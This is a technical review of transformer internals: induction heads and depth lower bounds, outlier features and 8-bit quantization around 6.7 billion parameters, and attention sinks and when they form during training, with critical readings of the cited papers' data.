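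Kapl and colleagues provide some of the causal evidence that was missing for larger models. In a 3-billion-parameter model, ablating induction heads reduced how much better the model predicted late tokens than early ones. The reduction was larger than from ablating function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Function-vector heads mattered more for performance on tasks with worked examples. Induction heads therefore contribute to in-context learning as Olsson and colleagues measured it, but have a more limited role in learning tasks from examples.

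### Why one layer is not enough

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that depth saves an enormous amount of size. In their version of the task, the model must output, for each token, whatever followed that token's most recent earlier occurrence. Suppose a one-layer transformer has h heads, hidden states of length m, and p bits of precision for each number. If it solves the task for every sequence of length n, then

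h × m × p ≥ c × n

for some positive constant c. The model's size must therefore grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. Two layers need only a fixed number of heads and a fixed hidden-state length, with precision that grows in proportion to log n, provided that there are no more than n different tokens. Going from a thousand tokens to a million multiplies the lower bound for one layer by 1,000 but only doubles the precision that two layers need.

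The proof uses a communication problem. Alice has a string of k bits, and Bob has a position in that string. Alice can send Bob one message, after which he must know the bit at his position. She doesn't know which bit he needs, so her message has to distinguish all 2ᵏ possible strings, which takes at least k bits.

Alice and Bob can turn this into an induction task by writing a sequence together. Bob writes a symbol before each of Alice's bits: a question mark before the bit he wants, and 0 before the others. A final question mark ends the sequence. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1, 0 and Bob wants the third, the sequence is

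0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 0 ?

The token after the earlier question mark is the bit Bob wants. If he could run a one-layer model that solves the induction task, its output at the end of the sequence would be that bit.

Bob doesn't know Alice's bits, but she can send him what he needs in a short message. Each head's output at the final question mark is a weighted average over all the tokens, and Alice can compute her tokens' share of it without seeing Bob's symbols. For each head, she sends the weighted average of her tokens' values and the logarithm of their total weight. Bob combines these with his own share to get the head's output. The message is roughly h × m × p bits long, and it must contain at least k bits. Since k is about half of n, this gives the bound.

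This shortcut fails with two layers because, after the first layer, the hidden states at Alice's positions can depend on Bob's symbols, so she can no longer compute her share alone. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) reports that similar arguments show that small one-layer models can't recognise correctly nested brackets, so the limit isn't specific to induction.

The theorem doesn't by itself explain why trained one-layer models lack induction heads. The small models of Olsson and colleagues had 12 heads per layer, hidden states of 768 numbers and a context length of 8,192 tokens. At 16 bits per number, h × m × p is about 147,000, so the bound doesn't exclude a one-layer model of that size. The proof also covers heads whose queries, keys and values are arbitrary functions of a token and its position, which are far more flexible than the matrices in a real head. A simpler and better explanation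 for these models is that a standard first-layer key contains no information about the preceding token. Training experiments also support this explanation. Sanford and colleagues cite work in which two-layer models learned an induction task that one-layer models struggled to learn.

An induction head might match the last two, five or ten tokens instead of just the current one. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough to represent such a head, however many tokens it matches.

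### Chains of look-ups

More depth does help when each look-up depends on the result of the previous one. Take the sequence

c d b c a b a

The final "a" appeared earlier, followed by "b". Before that, "b" was followed by "c", and earlier still, "c" was followed by "d". One look-up therefore gives "b", two give "c" and three give "d".

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, showed that the depth required for k look-ups grows only with the logarithm of k. A transformer can do k look-ups with log₂ k layers, rounded down, plus two. This gives two layers for one look-up, five layers for eight look-ups, and eight layers for 64 look-ups.

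A model needs so few layers because it processes all tokens at once. After two layers, every token can hold the result of its own first look-up. In the third layer, each token reads the result held at the position its look-up led to, and so completes two look-ups. A fourth layer brings the total to four, and each further layer doubles it. Sanford and colleagues report that trained transformers showed the same relationship between depth and the number of look-ups, and learned a solution similar to this construction.

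The construction proves that logarithmic depth is enough. The proof that it is also necessary, for models that are not extremely wide, depends on an unproven conjecture about parallel computing. The conjecture concerns machines that exchange messages in rounds, each with too little memory to hold the whole input. It holds that they need a number of rounds at least proportional to log N to tell one ring of N nodes from two separate rings of N/2 nodes. Sanford and colleagues showed that such machines can imitate each transformer layer in a constant number of rounds, so a much shallower transformer for long chains would let them distinguish the rings faster than the conjecture allows. If the conjecture is false, this argument for the lower bound fails, but the construction still works.

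### What depth explains in larger models

These results explain a threshold between one layer and two, but not a jump between models with, say, 24 and 36 layers. By the formula for chains, six layers are enough for up to 31 look-ups and 12 layers for up to 2,047. The difference between 24 and 36 layers would matter only if a task needed a very long chain, or steps that a model can't combine in this way.

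The bounds also describe what a transformer could compute with suitable parameters, not what it will learn. A deep model uses its layers for many purposes, and training may not find the shortest solution. Some of the small Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues tested couldn't continue a repeated sequence when training ended, although even the 70M model has six layers.

Extra depth can delay learning. Kapl and colleagues trained models to classify images whose labels changed with every sequence, so the models had to rely on the examples in the sequence. Averaged over eight seeds, four-layer models learned to do this earlier than 12-layer models, though both eventually reached almost 100 per cent accuracy. A comparison early in training would have made the smaller models look more capable.

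Kapl and colleagues also showed how a deep model can inherit induction heads from a shallow one. They started with a four-layer model and repeatedly duplicated its middle four layers until it had 36 layers and about 3 billion parameters. Each copy began with its original's parameters and then trained independently. Duplication disrupted the attention patterns only briefly.

At the end of training, the researchers selected the 12 of 576 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and traced them back through the duplications. All 12 came from four heads in the original model. Two of those four already had high scores before the first duplication, and ten of the 12 descended from them. The other two ancestors initially had low scores, and their descendants developed the pattern later.

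According to the training schedule, the first duplication occurred at about 6.5 billion tokens. The two early heads had therefore formed in a four-layer model by roughly the end of the window that Olsson and colleagues reported. Kapl and colleagues saved their checkpoints too far apart to show how abruptly the heads formed.

In the final grown model, strong induction heads recurred at the same place within layers that were a multiple of four apart. An ordinary 36-layer model, trained at full depth from the start on the same 100 billion tokens, showed no comparable repetition. Most of the grown model's strongest induction heads were therefore modified copies of a pattern that four layers could already support. This doesn't explain where the induction heads in ordinary deep models come from. Kapl and colleagues trained only one language model of each kind at each size, so the exact number of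 original heads that were copied could differ with another random seed.

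## Outlier features and the 6.7-billion threshold

The best-known sudden change at a specific parameter count occurs in the hidden state, not the attention weights. Dettmers et al. (2022) reported in *LLM.int8()* that outlier features, the few hidden dimensions with extreme values, suddenly spread to every layer as models grew from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters. Because attention heads take the hidden state as input, these dimensions could change attention throughout a model.

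### What counts as an outlier feature

In the models that Dettmers and colleagues examined, most hidden dimensions had values between about −3.5 and 3.5, while outlier features reached 3 to 20 times that size. A dimension counted as an outlier feature if it met three conditions:

- It has values with a magnitude of at least 6.
- These values occur in at least 25 per cent of the model's layers.
- They occur at 6 per cent or more of token positions.

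The researchers wanted to store models at lower precision, and they chose 6 because compressed models stopped getting worse once every dimension with values of 6 or more kept its full precision. They then set the other two cut-offs so that their smallest model, which they describe as having 125 million parameters, would have exactly one outlier feature. In their appendix, the model with a single outlier feature is OpenAI's GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and the feature appears in exactly 25 per cent of layers and 6 per cent of positions. The curve therefore starts low partly because of how the researchers defined an outlier feature.

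A fixed magnitude is also an awkward cut-off for comparing models. Halving all the values that enter a layer and doubling the layer's weights leaves the output unchanged, but it reduces a value of 10 to 5, which is below the cut-off.

### The jump and the model at 6 billion

Dettmers and colleagues reported that the share of layers affected rises from 65 to 100 per cent between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, and the share of token positions from 35 to 75 per cent. They measured ten models: four versions of GPT-2, five models that Meta AI trained with its Fairseq software, and GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI. Their appendix gives the figures for each, listed here from highest to lowest perplexity on C4, a collection of web pages:

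| Model | Perplexity | Outlier features | Layers affected | Positions affected | Median magnitude of the most common outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% | 7 |
| GPT-2 345M | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% | 7 |
| Fairseq 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% | 23 |
| GPT-2 762M | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 16% | 6 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | 9 |
| Fairseq 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | 21 |
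| Fairseq 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | 16 |
| GPT-J 6.0B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | 17 |
| Fairseq 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | 40 |
| Fairseq 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | 58 |

GPT-J is the only model with 6 billion parameters, and its figures are slightly lower than those in the main text. EleutherAI trained it with different software, on a different dataset (the Pile) and with a different way of encoding token positions. The jump between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters therefore comes from comparing two unrelated models, and any of these differences could contribute to it. Dettmers and colleagues included several model families to make sure that a software bug wasn't causing the outlier features. Mixing families works well for that purpose, but it can't locate a threshold to within 0.7 billion parameters.

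A large difference remains within the Fairseq family between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. The share of layers rises from 52 to 100 per cent and the share of positions from 18 to 75 per cent. The cut-offs alone don't explain this, since the median magnitude of the most common outlier also rises from 16 to 40. But there is no Fairseq model between these two sizes, so the change could be gradual over that 2.5-fold range.

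The Fairseq figures also vary in ways that size doesn't explain. From 1.3 to 2.7 billion parameters, the share of layers falls by 12 percentage points and the share of positions by 29. Dettmers and colleagues had only one model of each size, so they could not calculate error bars, and it is unclear how much these figures would change with a different random seed.

### What happens to attention without them

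To test whether outlier features matter, Dettmers and colleagues set them to zero just before the hidden states entered the attention heads. When they did this for each layer separately, so that a change in one would not affect the next, the largest attention weight that each token gave fell on average from about 40 to about 20 per cent. When they let the altered hidden states pass through the whole model, perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000 per cent.

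Removing seven random dimensions instead raised perplexity by only 0.1 per cent and lowered the largest attention weight by at most 0.3 per cent. This is strong evidence that the models depend on outlier features, but weaker evidence about what the features contribute, because setting a value of −40 to zero disturbs the hidden state far more than setting a value of 1 to zero. Replacing each outlier feature with its average would show whether its variation between tokens matters, or only its constant presence. One explanation is that extreme values let a head add almost nothing to the hidden state when no token holds information useful to it.

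Attention depends on outlier features even in models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, though the features may reach more layers in larger models. Removing the one outlier feature in the smallest GPT-2 lowered the largest attention weight from 45 to 19 per cent. Removing outlier features lowered it from 35 to 13 per cent in the 6.7-billion-parameter Fairseq model and from 55 to 10 per cent in GPT-J.

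The appendix also gives little support to the stronger claim that attention becomes very sparse above the threshold, with almost all the weight on a few tokens. Dettmers (2022) made this claim in *LLM.int8() and Emergent Features*, a blog post he calls a more speculative version of the paper. If it were true, one might expect the largest attention weight to rise. In the Fairseq models, that weight averages 32, 39, 45, 35 and 37 per cent, from the smallest model to the largest. These averages show no jump in attention to the top token, though they could miss a change in how the remaining weight is distributed.

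### The failure of 8-bit compression

Outlier features drew attention because they interfere with quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. A common method converts a list of numbers to 8-bit integers by dividing each one by the largest magnitude in the list, multiplying by 127 and rounding. A single extreme value makes the rounding coarser for all the others.

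Dettmers gives the example of a list in which nine values lie between −2.11 and 0.34 and the tenth is −67. The gap between representable numbers is then 67/127, or about 0.53. Rounding turns −0.10 and −0.23 into 0, and −0.28 and −0.38 into −0.53. Without the outlier, the gap would be less than 0.02. Giving each token its own scale doesn't help much, because an outlier feature can appear in almost every token's hidden state.

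LLM.int8(), the method that gave the paper its title, multiplies the outlier dimensions at 16-bit precision and everything else at 8-bit precision. The outlier dimensions make up only about 0.1 per cent of the total, so the model still needs only about half the memory. The researchers compared this with ordinary 8-bit compression on the Fairseq models, using perplexity on C4:

| Parameters | Uncompressed | Ordinary 8-bit, separate scales | Increase | LLM.int8() |
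|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 25.65 | 35.84 | 40% | 25.83 |
| 1.3B | 15.91 | 16.82 | 6% | 15.93 |
| 2.7B | 14.43 | 14.98 | 4% | 14.44 |
| 6.7B | 13.30 | 14.13 | 6% | 13.24 |
| 13B | 12.45 | 16.48 | 32% | 12.45 |

LLM.int8() preserved performance at every size, so the outlier dimensions account for most of the damage in the largest model. But the damage doesn't rise steadily with the share of layers that have outlier features. At 6.7 billion parameters, where every layer has them, ordinary compression raised perplexity by no more than at 1.3 billion. It raised perplexity sharply at 13 billion, and even more in the smallest model.

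The model size at which compression fails also depends on the compression method. Outlier features usually have only positive or only negative values, so a scale centred on zero wastes half its range. With a scale that shifts to fit the values, perplexity rose by less than 1 per cent at 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, and by 8 per cent at 13 billion.

The failure looks more like a threshold in OPT, a family of Meta models with up to 175 billion parameters. Dettmers and colleagues tested these models on four language-understanding benchmarks. Ordinary 8-bit compression began to fail at 6.7 billion parameters and reduced performance to chance at larger sizes, while LLM.int8() matched the uncompressed models.

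### The same data against perplexity

Dettmers and colleagues also plotted the shares of layers and positions against perplexity instead of parameter count. They described the result as a smooth exponential rise and concluded that "there is nothing sudden about emergence". In their view, perplexity determines when outlier features spread, and model size is only one of several things that affect it.

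The table supports part of this. The Fairseq model with 1.3 billion parameters is slightly smaller than the largest GPT-2, but it has a lower perplexity, twice as many outlier features and a larger share of affected layers. Across all ten models, the number of outlier features never falls as perplexity improves, but it sometimes falls as parameter count grows. The researchers slightly overstate the relationship with perplexity when they call it strictly monotonic, because four of the models have two outlier features each.

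The share of affected layers is much less smooth. It rises by 37 percentage points as perplexity falls from 25.7 to 13.8, and by another 38 as perplexity falls from 13.8 to 13.3. The steepest step therefore remains when the share is plotted against perplexity, and it still separates GPT-J from a Fairseq model. Within the Fairseq family, the share drops from 64 to 52 per cent as perplexity falls from 15.9 to 14.4, then rises to 100 per cent at 13.3. The published charts interpolate between the measured points, so their smooth curves aren't evidence that the change is gradual.

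Perplexity on C4 is also an imperfect measure of quality, because it favors models trained on similar web pages. Plotting outlier features against perplexity gives good reason to doubt that parameter count causes the jump, but ten models from three families aren't enough to show whether the features spread smoothly. Closely spaced checkpoints of a single model would be a better test.

Dettmers writes that outlier features emerge gradually, but also that models above and below 6.7 billion parameters behave so differently that researchers should not generalise from one group to the other. These conclusions are hard to combine, but in his account the features grow gradually until all layers use the same dimensions for them, which changes how the model works. In models of 2.7 to 6 billion parameters, about 60 per cent of layers use the same dimension. He suggests measuring the features in several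 small models and extrapolating, which would make sense only if their growth is predictable.

### Training choices

Some large models were much easier to compress than others of similar size. BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, lost relatively little accuracy under simple 8-bit compression, while OPT, with 175 billion, lost a lot. The two differ in architecture, data and training method, so comparing them doesn't reveal the cause.

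In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) therefore trained their own models from scratch and changed one choice at a time. They kept the architecture fixed at 6 billion parameters and trained each version for up to 75,000 steps. They then compressed the models to 8 bits and measured how much the average score on eight tasks changed.

Stronger weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at each training step, made compression less harmful. Compression lowered the model's score by 0.09 per cent with a strong setting of 0.1, compared with 1.36 per cent at 0.001. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training update, eliminated the drop at the weaker setting. More dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, made compression more harmful.

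The number format used in training also mattered. Bfloat16 covers a wider range of magnitudes than float16 but is less precise. With a weight decay of 0.01, compression lowered the float16 model's score by 1.73 per cent but did not lower the bfloat16 model's. In an example layer, the rounding error in the float16 model's activations was 6.9 times that in the bfloat16 model's.

Ahmadian and colleagues then combined the best settings to train models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model's average score was 77.31 before compression and 77.39 after. On three of the tasks, it lost 0.01 per cent, while OPT with 66 billion parameters lost about 42 per cent. None of their 6-billion-parameter versions or fully trained models had outlier features under the cut-offs that Dettmers and colleagues used.

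This is strong evidence against a universal threshold at 6.7 billion parameters. Models well above that size can work normally without outlier features as originally defined, and ordinary compression barely affects these models. Most of the 6-billion-parameter versions performed about equally well before compression but differed in how well they tolerated it, so low perplexity is unlikely to cause the problem by itself.

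The experiments are less useful for explaining why OPT collapses when compressed. The largest loss among the training variations was 1.73 per cent, far smaller than OPT's. Longer training might have widened the differences, since the damage from compression increased with the number of steps, but Ahmadian and colleagues did not reproduce a collapse like OPT's and then remove it by changing one setting.

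Whether a model appears to lack outlier features also depends on how one counts them. When Ahmadian and colleagues used a relative cut-off of four standard deviations above the mean, they found 55 outlier dimensions in their 410-million-parameter model and 7 in their 6-billion-parameter model. Neither this count nor one with a lower fixed cut-off clearly predicted how well a model would tolerate compression.

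*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that weight decay affects massive activations, a related phenomenon in which individual values become extremely large. Their peak magnitude is proportional to weight decay raised to the power −1/2, with a measured exponent of −0.51. Increasing weight decay a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.1, would reduce the peak about tenfold. If outlier features respond similarly, a fixed cut-off could detect them under one training setting and miss them under another, even at the same model size.

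### Models trained without outlier features

Outlier features also appear in models far below the supposed threshold. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) reports that they emerge early in training. The researchers penalised extreme values while training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens. With its weights and activations stored in 4 bits, the model was competitive with an ordinary 16-bit model.

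Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, prevented outliers from forming by changing three parts of the training set-up:

1. They replaced Adam, the usual optimizer, with Muon. Adam adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, which can favour individual hidden dimensions. Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole.
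2. They used a normalisation layer with one learned multiplier for all dimensions, so that it could not amplify some more than others.
3. They added a learned matrix that spreads large values from the embeddings across dimensions.

Park and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using about 2 per cent more computation than standard training. They measured outliers by excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and large when a few values are extreme. Excess kurtosis was 0.04 in their model and 1,818.56 in standard models. After 4-bit compression, their model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, while a model trained with Adam averaged 26.5.

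This makes it hard to argue that a useful language model needs outlier features. It doesn't test the threshold directly, because the model has only 1.4 billion parameters and the method might work less well in much larger ones. Ahmadian and colleagues' 52-billion-parameter model provides evidence at a larger size, but they didn't train it with these techniques.

Researchers have proposed other ways to avoid outliers, based on different explanations of their origin. In *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?*, Liao and Monz (2024) adapted an earlier softmax replacement to models that predict the next token. *TWEO* (2025) attributes extreme outliers mainly to MLPs, whose weight matrices gradually align with each other during training and amplify certain inputs. On this account, outliers are largely a mechanical side effect rather than a representation of anything in the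 text.

### Outliers and the choice of axes

Researchers can also remove outlier features from a finished model without changing what it computes. *QuaRot* (2024) describes a method that rotates the hidden state, mixing its dimensions, and adjusts the weights to compensate. Take a hidden state with four dimensions:

(60, 2, −1, 1) becomes (31, 28, 31, 30)

The two lists have the same length as vectors, and reversing the rotation recovers the original exactly. Each rotated value is half the sum of the four original values, after flipping some of their signs. With 4,096 dimensions, the same kind of rotation would spread a single value of 60 into values of about 0.94 each.

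A rotated model would therefore have few or no outlier features by the original definition, even though its attention weights and predictions would be identical. Whether the large values are concentrated in a few dimensions depends on the axes in which the model stores its hidden state. Rotation spreads the large component over many dimensions, and removing it would presumably do as much damage as in Dettmers and colleagues' ablation. A jump in the number of outlier features thus does not necessarily mean that the model has started to compute something new.

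*OffQ* (2026) reports that values remain unevenly spread even after the best rotation methods, so storing weights, activations, and saved keys and values all in 4 bits is still unreliable.

### A test on newer models

An informal test suggests that the threshold may not exist in more recent models. In *outlier features*, the blogger arb8020 applied the original cut-offs to five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The average share of layers affected was 30 to 35 per cent at every size, and the share of positions affected was 66 to 79 per cent. Neither share changed noticeably with perplexity, which ranged from 22.3 to 9.0. Seven mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, showed no clear pattern either.

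These results are not directly comparable with those of Dettmers and colleagues, who found at most seven outlier features in any model. arb8020 counted 9,212 in the smallest Qwen3 model, which has only 1,024 hidden dimensions, so the count must include something other than distinct dimensions. Dettmers and colleagues also reported that, above the threshold, a few dimensions have extreme values in every layer. The larger Qwen3 models could show the same pattern without it raising arb8020's shares much, because those shares are averages over all the counted outliers.

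## Attention sinks

Attention sinks are tokens that attract attention whatever their content. They are closely linked to extreme values in the hidden state, but do not share the threshold those values have at 6.7 billion parameters, and occur even in a model with 14 million. The most abrupt change on record happened during the training of a single model, when the share of heads with a sink rose from 7 to 70 per cent between two checkpoints.

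### How a head adds almost nothing

An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to read can put nearly all its attention on a token whose value vector is close to zero.

Suppose a head can attend to two irrelevant tokens with the values (1, 1) and (0, 1). If it splits its attention evenly between them, it adds (0.5, 1) to the hidden state, which is noise. If there is also a first token with the value (0.02, 0.01), and the head gives it 96 per cent of its attention and the others 2 per cent each, the head adds only about (0.04, 0.05).

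Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe an attention head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, it attends to the special marker that opens the text. The marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head changes the hidden state a lot after an apostrophe and very little otherwise.

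The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it. It can attend only to itself, so its hidden state doesn't depend on the rest of the text. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token's keys and values in Meta's LLaMA3-8B were much shorter vectors than those of other tokens. Despite its short key, the first token gets a high attention score because the score is based on a dot product, which also depends on the angle between the two vectors, and its key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries. Because its values are short, it adds very little to the attention output.

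The sink can form at a token other than the first. Gu and colleagues trained small models on texts in which the first two tokens had been replaced with random ones, and the sink mostly moved to the second token. When they always put the same token in second or third place, the sink moved to that token. They also gave already trained LLaMA and Mistral models a single token repeated over and over. Every position then had the same hidden state, so the attention spread out and no head had a sink at the first token.

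### Massive activations

In many models, the first token's hidden state contains a few values far larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these values massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* and found some up to 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in two fixed dimensions, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Outlier features, by contrast, recur across many tokens.

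Massive activations stay nearly the same whatever the input, and Sun and colleagues found that models need them as constant bias terms. The normalisation step before each attention layer helps to explain how they produce a sink. It divides the hidden state by the typical size of its entries, so a hidden state with four dimensions might change as follows:

(1000, 1, −2, 1) becomes (2, 0.002, −0.004, 0.002)

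The entries that distinguished this token from others have almost vanished, so each head receives nearly the same input whichever word opens the text. The head can learn to turn that input into a key that matches most queries and a value close to zero. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes how attention concentrates on these tokens in the layers after massive activations first appear.

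The massive activations come from an MLP. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single dimension of that MLP's input controls them. The MLP produces massive activations once that dimension's value is large enough or, in some models, small enough.

Sinks can exist without massive activations, though. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed how one model computed its value vectors. The largest activation, averaged over layers, fell from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received 30 per cent of all attention, compared with 47 per cent in the standard model.

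### The discovery of sinks

Researchers noticed the pattern before today's large models existed. Barbero and colleagues report that 2019 papers called it "null attention" or, in Google's BERT, a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing.

Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues coined the term "attention sink" in the 2023 paper *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They were studying models that process long texts through a sliding window, which normally discards the oldest tokens. They showed that these models perform well only if they keep the first tokens as well as the recent ones, even though the first tokens usually mean little. They also found that the first two layers of Llama-2-7B attended mostly to nearby tokens, while the later layers attended heavily to the start of the text.

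### Sinks across model sizes

To compare models, Gu and colleagues calculated the share of attention heads in each model that have a sink. They counted a head as having a sink if its attention weight on the first token, averaged over the tokens of a text, exceeded 0.3. They always used texts of 64 tokens, because the share tends to fall as texts get longer.

One study found attention sinks even in the Pythia model with 14 million parameters. Pythia was the only one of the five model families it compared in which larger models tended to have more sinks. In LLaMA2, the share of attention heads with sinks was 92 per cent at both 7 and 13 billion parameters.

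Barbero and colleagues did find an increase with size in Meta's Llama 3.1 family, using a stricter cut-off of 0.8:

| Llama 3.1 model | Layers | Heads | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3% |

This looks more like a gradual rise that levels off than a sudden jump, although three sizes are too few to be sure. The share of heads with sinks also depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.3, Gu and colleagues found sinks in 99 per cent of the heads in LLaMA3-8B, an earlier model of the same size. The comparison is rough because the texts also differed, but it suggests that nearly all heads in the 8B model already have a sink and that larger models mainly have stronger ones.

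Training choices can affect attention sinks as much as model size does. Gu and colleagues trained models with about 60 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and varied only the weight decay. The share of heads with a sink was 15 per cent without weight decay and 41 per cent with a setting of 0.5. It fell to 6 per cent at a setting of 2, but that model also predicted text much worse.

Attention sinks also depend strongly on context length. Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, changing only the context length. Sinks were almost absent with a context of 128 tokens and common with longer ones. They developed during training, generally faster with longer contexts.

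### Do sinks prevent over-mixing?

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much information tokens exchange. Too much exchange over many layers can make the tokens' hidden states almost indistinguishable.

They measure mixing by how much a small change to token i alters the final hidden state of a later token j. For a model with L layers, they prove that

effect of i on j ≤ Cᴸ × the sum, over all paths from i to j, of the product of the weights along the path

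Here C limits how much any one layer can amplify a change. A path records which token carries the change at each layer. The change might move from i to j in one step and then stay there, or pass through several tokens in between. The weight of each step is the sum of the attention weights of all heads, plus a term for information that stays at the same token. Deeper models and longer texts have more paths, and more heads can increase the weight of each step.

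Sinks reduce the weights on paths between ordinary tokens. If a sink takes 80 per cent of the attention that heads would otherwise spread over those tokens, each weight shrinks to a fifth of its value. A path that moves between tokens three times then contributes 0.008 times as much. But the formula gives an upper limit, and it treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token also changes where heads attend.

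To test this, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through Gemma 7B. It spread much further when they removed the opening marker. This fits their account, but removing the marker may also damage the model in other ways. In a small model they had trained with the marker always in first place, removing it eliminated the sinks but raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

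The theory correctly predicts that sinks become more common with longer contexts and, in Llama 3.1, with size. It explains less well why sinks stay about as common across sizes in other families. The small models trained with different context lengths also reached similar losses, so those trained on short texts did about as well on short texts with hardly any sinks.

### When sinks form during training

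In the 60-million-parameter models of Gu and colleagues, sinks appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps, or roughly 1 to 2 billion tokens, and then became more common. This is close to when Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form in their small models. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) also reports a sharp rise in attention to the first token during the training of a model with the Pythia-410M architecture, mainly in the middle and later layers.

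In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed the process in three larger models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The last two come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu describes ten checkpoints per model but lists nine for Pythia, nine for OLMo and eight for OLMoE.

Xu tested the heads on 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens, each with one token that occurred twice. At the second occurrence, Xu measured each head's selectivity for the first token of the sequence, which is the attention the head gave that token divided by a baseline for other tokens. A head counted as a sink head if this selectivity was at least 30 and higher than its selectivity for any of five other patterns.

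In Pythia, the share of sink heads rose from 11 per cent at 6 billion tokens to 46 per cent at 80 billion and 58 per cent at the end of training. In OLMoE, it rose from 3.5 per cent at 20 billion tokens to 42 per cent at 104 billion and eventually to 76 per cent. In OLMo, it was zero at 52 billion tokens, 7.4 per cent at 117 billion and 70.3 per cent at 264 billion, and later levelled off at 81 per cent. Xu calls the change in OLMo a sharp phase transition and the changes in the other two models gradual.

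### How sharp was the jump in OLMo?

Xu's description depends on a logarithmic axis for training tokens. The table compares the jump with an early stretch of growth in each of the other models, using Xu's counts of sink heads:

| Model | Training tokens | Share of sink heads | Rise per billion tokens | Rise per doubling of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 to 21 billion | 11% to 30% | 1.3 points | 11 points |
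| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 to 104 billion | 3.5% to 42% | 0.5 points | 16 points |
| OLMo 1B | 117 to 264 billion | 7% to 70% | 0.4 points | 54 points |

The share rose far faster in OLMo when measured per doubling of training tokens, but per token it rose fastest in Pythia, and no faster in OLMo than in OLMoE. OLMo's sinks formed later in training, when each doubling covers many more tokens, so a similar rise per token looks much steeper on a logarithmic axis.

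The interval is also wide, spanning 147 billion tokens and 70,000 training steps, so the change could have been sudden or spread across the whole interval. Xu calls the two checkpoints "adjacent published checkpoints", but Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) announces a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps, which would put 69 more between them. The card marks these as "coming soon", so they may not have been available to Xu. For Pythia, Xu reports that 154 checkpoints exist but used only a few of them.

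The cut-off of 30 could also exaggerate the jump. If the baseline is the average weight of about 250 other tokens, a selectivity of 30 corresponds to an attention weight of about 11 per cent. Xu's tables show how many heads passed the cut-off, but not how many were just below it at 117 billion tokens.

The change affected much of the model. At 117 billion tokens, all 19 sink heads were in three neighbouring layers, and none of the 160 heads in the last ten layers were sink heads. At 264 billion tokens, 130 of those 160 were. Massive activations might be a shared cause, since they persist from an early layer through later ones and could give many heads a usable sink at once. Xu didn't track massive activations to test this.

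Xu also misidentifies OLMo's training data. The paper states that OLMo and OLMoE both trained on DCLM, a collection of web text, and attributes their different curves to architecture. According to Ai2's model card, however, OLMo 1B trained on version 1.7 of Dolma, a different collection, and the model's online repository, *OLMo-1B-0724-hf*, also lists Dolma. If OLMoE did train on DCLM, the two models differ in both data and architecture, so comparing them can't show which one explains the curves.

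Xu acknowledges that each model comes from a single training run, and that more closely spaced checkpoints could make the transition look sharper or smoother. Another run of OLMo might produce sinks at a different time or pace. The use of random test texts could also affect the results. When Gu and colleagues replaced natural text with random tokens, the share of heads with a sink fell from 97 to 75 per cent in Mistral-7B and from 99 to 91 per cent in LLaMA3-8B.

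### Middle layers first

In all three models, sinks formed first in the middle or later layers. In OLMo, they first appeared in the fifth of 16 layers, and the third layer had none until 264 billion tokens into training. In OLMoE, middle layers had sinks by 20 billion tokens, but the third layer had none until 2.5 trillion. Pythia never developed any in its first four layers.

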